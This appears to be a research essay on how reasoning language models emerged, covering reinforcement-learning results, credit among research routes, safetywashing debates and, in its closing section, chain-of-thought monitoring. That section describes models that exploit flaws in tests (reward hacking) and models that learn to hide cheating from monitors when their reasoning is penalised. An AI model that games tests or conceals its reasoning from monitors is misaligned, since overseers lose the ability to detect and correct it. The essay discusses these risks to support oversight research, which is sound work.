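| MATH-500 | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

Training made the model far more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but the base model could solve slightly more problems given enough attempts. In another test, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But after shorter training runs with six different algorithms, every trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts.

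Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the AIME problems it solved least often, and found at least one soundly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests. The base model could also backtrack before any reinforcement learning. In one AIME solution, picked from 2,048 samples, it calculated a negative number of residents in a town, rejected this as impossible, tried again twice and reached the right answer, 73.

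The researchers contrast this with Go, where AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so a language model needs pretraining before it can produce attempts worth rewarding. But pretraining also limits the model, because attempts that stray far from what it has learned are mostly nonsense.

Yue and colleagues tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero's lasted thousands. They leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies reporting that longer, carefully controlled training does this. It also cites studies that find improvements when they judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and others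 that agree with Yue and colleagues.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments on five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to questions on which every attempt fails, because GRPO learns nothing from them. To address this, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Training can therefore take a model past its base model's limits, but here it did so with the help of a teacher's solutions.

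A rough calculation shows why small differences between base models can matter so much. According to Brown's slides, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question when it trained R1-Zero. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, 56% of these groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. If it solves the question once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 does. As base models improve, the same training method can go from teaching them almost nothing to teaching them quickly.

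### Why some base models improve and others stall

Two base models with similar scores can respond very differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two 3-billion-parameter models identical training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%, with a jump in accuracy and answer length around step 30, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached only 30%.

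Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often before training. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, still backtracked little, so size alone didn't explain the difference.

They then had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed these habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen, and did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens gave no benefit, so extra length alone wasn't enough. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits also let Llama match Qwen, without any Countdown examples.

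This weakens the bottleneck argument, because researchers could have made some base models ready sooner. A team that knew backtracking mattered could have added examples of it to the training data instead of waiting for a better model. Since the examples didn't have to be correct, people could perhaps have written them. But Countdown is a simple game, and the experiment doesn't show that this would have worked for GPT-2 or GPT-3 on harder problems.

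### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found that a starting model with the right abilities needs very little training to reason at length. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already had some training beyond text prediction, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with long chains of thought for 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, above o1-preview's 44.6%.

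They also found a crude way to make the model reason for longer. When the model was about to stop, their software blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait", after which the model often caught its mistakes. This raised the score to 56.7%. The exam had only 30 problems, so the three scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers, and the differences between them are imprecise.

The team's automated grader marked only 53.6% of the example solutions correct. As with Countdown, the reasoning shown in the examples seems to have mattered more than whether their answers were correct. Training on all 59,000 examples the team had collected was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000.

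*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the s1 work, concludes that reasoning capability is "latent in pretrained weights". That is plausible, because a thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. However, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's chains of thought could solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. Such examples may therefore teach new strategies as well as bring out existing ones.

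Muennighoff and colleagues also took their examples from an existing reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and their follow-up used chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Their 26 minutes measure how quickly a suitable model can learn to reason once another reasoning model exists, not how long people would have taken to build the first one.

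### When base models were ready

Yue and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison with older models. Before reinforcement learning, their Qwen model solved 34.5% of MATH-500 with one attempt, and the training more than doubled that score. Google's Minerva, published in June 2022, scored 33.6% on the full MATH test. By this measure, Google had a base model good enough for reinforcement learning more than two years before o1.

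Minerva may still have been a worse starting point. It might have lacked a tendency to backtrack, and with 540 billion parameters, it needed roughly 77 times as much compute per token as a 7-billion-parameter model, a serious disadvantage in reinforcement learning, which requires generating a great many tokens. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, put forward by Latent Space's hosts, that reasoning models could have appeared only after GPT-4.

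Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, while Brown told Latent Space that the signs convinced him around October or November. If Minerva was good enough, a suitable base model had existed for roughly 12 to 17 months by then. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first suitable model, the gap was only about three to eight months. OpenAI then took 10 to 15 months to release o1.

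### An illustrative calculation

This calculation uses invented rates to show how the credit for one line of work depends on what the others would have achieved without it.

Suppose that once base models are ready, oversight research, game search and engineering are three independent routes to reasoning models. Each has a constant chance of succeeding each month, at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it would take two years on average by itself. The expected wait for the first success is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. With all three routes, that is 1/1.5 years, or 8 months. With only two, it is 12 months.

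| Rates per year | Change | Expected wait before → after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | remove one route | 8 → 12 months | 4 months |
| 1.0, 0.25, 0.25 | remove the fastest | 8 → 24 months | 16 months |
| 1.0, 0.25, 0.25 | remove a slow one | 8 → 9.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | remove one, and the other two slow to 0.4 | 8 → 15 months | 7 months |

If the other routes don't slow down, the delay equals the original wait multiplied by *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the removed route's share of the total rate. Doubling the share from one third to two thirds quadruples the delay, from 4 months to 16. The last row allows for routes helping each other, such as when one group makes a dataset or tests an algorithm that the others use.

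The table also assumes that rates stay constant, although better base models should make every route easier. If all the rates double each year, removing the fastest route lengthens the expected wait from about 6 months to about 13. That is a delay of about 7 months, compared with 16 under constant rates, because improving base models speed up the remaining routes. Under this weaker version of the bottleneck argument, a delay of several years is unlikely as long as at least one serious route remains.

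### Which rates the evidence constrains

The history contains only one first success, so it provides little evidence about the total rate. If the actual wait was eight months, the usual 90% range for the average wait runs from under three months to about 13 years.

There is better evidence of how much OpenAI sped up the individual components. Shen and colleagues trained a model to rank mathematical solutions a month before OpenAI published its verifiers, and ByteDance used checked answers as a reward before o1, so without OpenAI those components would have arrived only slightly later. But before o1, nobody outside OpenAI is known to have combined them into a model that reasoned at length.

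The rate is also hard to divide among the three routes. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 are evidence for a high rate for engineering, but both came after o1, so they don't show what engineering alone would have achieved in 2023. At OpenAI, people from all three routes worked on the same model. Work on one route also helped the others, but nobody has measured how much slower ByteDance and DeepSeek would have been without the methods they took from RLHF.

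How quickly rivals followed o1 is much clearer. By the end of January 2025, Google, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all had reasoning models, or about one new developer a month. Muennighoff and colleagues list AIME scores of 60.0% for Google's model, 50.0% for Qwen's and 79.8% for DeepSeek's, all higher than o1-preview's.

Lambert thinks that base models became good enough around 2024. If rivals had been succeeding at a rate of one a month since January 2024, the chance of seeing none in the eight months before o1 would have been about 1 in 3,000. This overstates the contrast between the periods before and after o1, because base models kept improving and laboratories that all started in September would finish at around the same time. But something evidently changed when o1 appeared.

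OpenAI's rivals had an easier task because OpenAI had removed much of the uncertainty. Brown told Sequoia Capital that "the actual path to get here was never clear". After o1, a rival that got poor results had reason to keep trying and fewer approaches to test. Later teams could also train on the output of existing reasoning models, as Muennighoff and colleagues did. Brown noted that faster and more capable models also make experiments easier to repeat.

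McGrew said that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years before it spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in "just a few months". OpenAI spent some of those years waiting for better base models, so the contrast exaggerates how hard the discovery was. Still, the followers' speed doesn't show how long they would have taken on their own. A route that made OpenAI's project succeed sooner could deserve substantial credit even if it had little direct effect on the other laboratories, because they moved so quickly once OpenAI had succeeded.

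## Did the oversight framing speed the work up or only name it?

In 2021 OpenAI trained a verifier for school mathematics and justified it on grounds of efficiency. In 2023 it trained another, with labels for each step, and gave alignment as one reason. The methods were similar enough to show that researchers can build a verifier without a theory of oversight. Any credit for the framing (the reasons researchers give to managers, recruits and readers) is therefore separate from credit for the research. The framing deserves some only if the work would have come later, or not at all, without it.

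### Money, recruits, managers and readers

A safety rationale could have helped OpenAI's researchers get funding for the step labels, attract staff, win support inside the company, or justify publication.

A program can check final answers at almost no cost, whereas OpenAI paid human labellers to judge solutions step by step. A manager who cared only about test scores might well have questioned the expense, and the alignment argument was one way to justify it. But OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, who approved the spending or why. Two years earlier, the company had paid people to write the GSM8K problems without any alignment argument, so it would probably have bought good mathematics data anyway, though perhaps less of it.

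There is better evidence about staff, but most of it concerns RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a defence of his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, Paul Christiano recalls that Geoffrey Irving joined the company in 2017 hoping to start with human feedback and then go beyond it. Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which had to build much of the infrastructure for that work. He later moved to DeepMind and co-wrote its process supervision study, so at least one person came to both lines of work through an alignment agenda. Christiano thinks the best argument that alignment researchers did harm is that they helped to train language models at all, whatever RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI's mathematics team may have recruited differently, because its core aim of better reasoning would also have appealed to people with no interest in alignment.

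The internal debate that Noam Brown described to Latent Space was about running out of training data. He joined OpenAI in July 2023, after the process supervision paper, so he could have missed earlier arguments about safety. But OpenAI's announcement suggests that such arguments wouldn't have added much internal support for the work. It said that an alignment tax can hinder the adoption of safer methods because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. Managers under that pressure would respond to the higher score even without the safety argument.

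The framing most plausibly mattered by encouraging OpenAI to publish. OpenAI released all its step labels "to encourage related research" and said that wider use of process supervision would have good side effects for alignment. A purely commercial project would not have had that reason to help its competitors. At about the same time, OpenAI's RLSlow project was producing its first convincing results, and OpenAI kept that method secret. This evidence is only suggestive, because a way to train reasoning models was worth far more commercially than a set of labels, and OpenAI had published its 2021 verifier paper without a safety argument.

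If the oversight framing did lead OpenAI to release its labels, the release mainly helped parallel test-time compute. Snell and colleagues started from those labels, and Math-Shepherd aimed to replace them with cheaper ones. The benefit to serial reasoning is harder to find. DeepSeek worked on step verifiers and then left them out of R1, so the release may even have slowed DeepSeek down.

Even if the framing did speed the work up through these channels, it may have saved very little time. In the earlier illustration with three equal routes to reasoning models, the expected wait was eight months. If the framing accounted for a quarter of the oversight route's rate of success, which is another invented number, removing it would lengthen the wait by about three weeks.

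### The charge of alignment washing

When OpenAI announced its result in May 2023, some readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, were sceptical. One, who had seen only an excerpt, wondered how much "alignment washing" was going on and asked what alignment could mean for a mathematics problem, but allowed that the full paper might explain. Another objected that the experiments measured capability and were connected to safety only by analogy. A third claimed to be shocked that more careful human feedback had produced better results.

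The objection about measurement holds, since OpenAI counted correct final answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already proposed that researchers in such cases measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves ordinary performance, then ask whether the balance between the two has shifted. They call gains in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal "capabilities externalities". Two of their examples resemble verifiers. Training on human preferences can make models generally more capable because users prefer smarter models, and making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate.

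OpenAI reported only ordinary performance. DeepMind had also counted faulty reasoning separately from wrong answers. It found that training on human-written solutions produced about as many wrong answers as training on checked answers, but much less faulty reasoning behind the right ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve a safety score with little change in capability. By that standard, DeepMind's study has the stronger claim to be safety research, although OpenAI's became better known.

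Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the complaint into a statistic. They use the word safetywashing for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety, and they tested whether common safety benchmarks make this easy:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
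3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and 0% means no relation.

MT-Bench, an alignment benchmark in which a language model grades conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment tests tracked general capability about as closely as the capability benchmarks tracked each other.

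That calculation is unnecessary for OpenAI's process supervision result, because the result was a score on MATH, one of the twelve benchmarks that Ren and colleagues use to define capability.

That doesn't prove that process supervision was safetywashing. Ren and colleagues compared benchmarks across many models, which can't show whether one particular method makes a model safer. OpenAI's claim that its method was safer went untested, so it wasn't refuted. Even if the claim was misleading, it could still have sped the work up by bringing in money and people.

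### Whether a capability gain counts against safety work

*The case for a negative alignment tax* acknowledges that safetywashing is a real danger but welcomes safety methods that also improve capability. It argues that commercial pressure for more capable AI isn't going away, so methods that companies need in order to compete have the best prospects. Its main example is RLHF, which all the major developers use, including some that seem to care little about alignment.

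The post also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This somewhat supports the idea that a safety rationale could recruit people, because the capability gains would apparently not have put off most of these researchers.

If companies adopt a method because it performs better, a safety rationale can speed up adoption only until someone demonstrates that performance. By May 2023 OpenAI had reported a higher score, and a competitor could adopt the method for that reason alone, without considering the argument about alignment.

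One commenter on the post doubted that RLHF's performance gains come from its safety part. Raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the commenter expected that rewarding only helpfulness would produce a model at least as capable. The success of Math-Shepherd's automatic labels similarly suggests that verifiers could do without the human endorsement on which OpenAI's safety argument rested.

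### Christiano's estimate and its critics

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called this a wild guess, but he gave reasons for thinking the number small:

- Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it.
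- Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF.
- As RLHF became more valuable commercially, it became increasingly certain that somebody would develop it.
- Holding back a useful method leads people to underestimate what models can do. Progress then speeds up when they find out, which makes up for part of the delay.

His main critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and had succeeded mostly because of RLHF. The critic also disputed that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Before ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which shared many people.

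Part of the dispute was about what counted as investment. The critic put total spending on AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence one to two weeks closer, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it one to four weeks closer. The critic's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into advanced AI and to intensify a race between Google and Microsoft. These estimates are for a product launch, so the research behind it would account for only part of the effect.

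Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have made no net difference. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". Giving work credit for how much sooner something happened than it otherwise would have relies on the same view.

Christiano's argument that others would have done the work applies even better to verifiers than to RLHF. Shen and colleagues were ranking solutions to mathematics problems before OpenAI published its verifiers, and majority voting gave much of the same benefit without training a second model. His argument about small numbers applies less well, because OpenAI's mathematics team was trying to improve reasoning and its capability gains weren't a by-product of safety work.

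The critic also believed that the safety framing had eased qualms about the work. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was motivated by safety and would have declined to work on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was clearing the way for commercial products. Christiano doubted this because Schulman likes to make useful things. The same disagreement applies to the 2023 process supervision study, which Schulman co-authored. But that team openly aimed at better mathematics, so it would have had less need for reassurance that the work served safety.

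Christiano agrees on one point with the people who complained of alignment washing. He rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and says each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He was keen, for instance, on getting more correct answers in areas where people can't easily judge them and training offers no other feedback. GSM8K and MATH don't fit that description, since both come with answer keys. OpenAI could reasonably reply that researchers need an answer key to test whether a verifier works before using it on problems without one.

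Christiano concludes that because other people will advance capabilities anyway, useful safety work does little harm by advancing them too. Hendrycks and Mazeika share his premise but think safety researchers should therefore leave capabilities to everyone else and work on neglected problems.

### Cicero's reception as safety research

People have also seen safety benefits in work that came from games, such as Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Brown and his colleagues at Meta released in late 2022. Brown told Latent Space that safety researchers liked its separate planning system because it let them interpret what Cicero was trying to do and steer it.

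Their praise came after Cicero's release, so it can't have sped up the work. It does suggest that researchers' stated reasons are a poor guide to who did oversight research. Cicero was built to win a board game, yet it had a plan that people could inspect. A verifier presented as alignment work was tested only on whether it found right answers.

### From grading the chain of thought to reading it

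Since 2025, prominent safety researchers, some of whom had worked on process supervision, have warned about the risks of directly rewarding the chain of thought, a method OpenAI proposed in 2023. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to keep the chain of thought readable by a monitor, an automated system that would flag signs of misbehaviour, such as a model writing "Let's hack" before it exploits a flaw in its tests.

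"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why a model's reasoning may be informative. On hard tasks, the model has to write its reasoning down because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. On easier tasks, it may think aloud only out of habit, which is less dependable. Training that rewards the final answer helps in both cases, because it gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look harmless.

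Grading a model's reasoning gives it an incentive to hide cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks out of 10,000 and says so each time in its chain of thought. If its developers penalise any mention of cheating there, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by not mentioning it. If it then cheats on 50 tasks and mentions none of them, a monitor that used to catch 100 cases catches none, and the developers may think they have solved the problem.

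Korbak and colleagues therefore list process supervision, with the DeepMind and OpenAI studies as examples, among the practices that could make a chain of thought less faithful. They cite a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI as evidence of the danger. Baker had co-written OpenAI's process supervision study, and he is a senior author of the position paper. Irving also co-wrote the position paper, and Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who had both co-written the OpenAI study, endorsed it. Some people who had worked on process supervision were evidently revising their own advice.

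Korbak and colleagues still find it plausible that some forms of process supervision could make models much better aligned, and say that developers might reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning in exchange. They also warn that much more training on outcomes could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, one of the problems that process supervision was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's 2023 experiment used its verifier only to rank finished solutions, so their warnings don't apply to it directly.

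The position paper also gives evidence about how OpenAI trained o1. It lists o1 among its examples of reasoning models, which it describes as models whose chains of thought are not directly supervised during training. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, both leading figures in OpenAI's work on reasoning, co-wrote the paper. The description is general and does not disclose o1's method, but it weakens the claim in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that o1 owed its success to rewards for each step.

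Developers now treat grading the chain of thought as an error to investigate. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered that some of the automated graders used to train its recent models could see the reasoning, and Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI that OpenAI's mistake had probably done little damage. But it noted that the published evidence couldn't rule out a subtler effect, in which a model learns to stop mentioning misaligned goals it had rarely mentioned before.

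The safety idea developers adopted is thus to read the chain of thought, and following it means being wary of the kind of training OpenAI recommended in 2023. It depends on models that reason at length, so it looks more like a consequence of reasoning models than a reason for building them. Like the earlier proposals from Ought and OpenAI, it is meant to judge how a system reaches its results as well as the results themselves.

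Monitoring may not last either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that changes to training rewards or network design could end readable reasoning, and proposes ways to track it that need few resources. In the documents that accompany its model releases, OpenAI now reports how well monitors can read the models, and it has added results for older ones, including o1. But *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that safety researchers believed Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.
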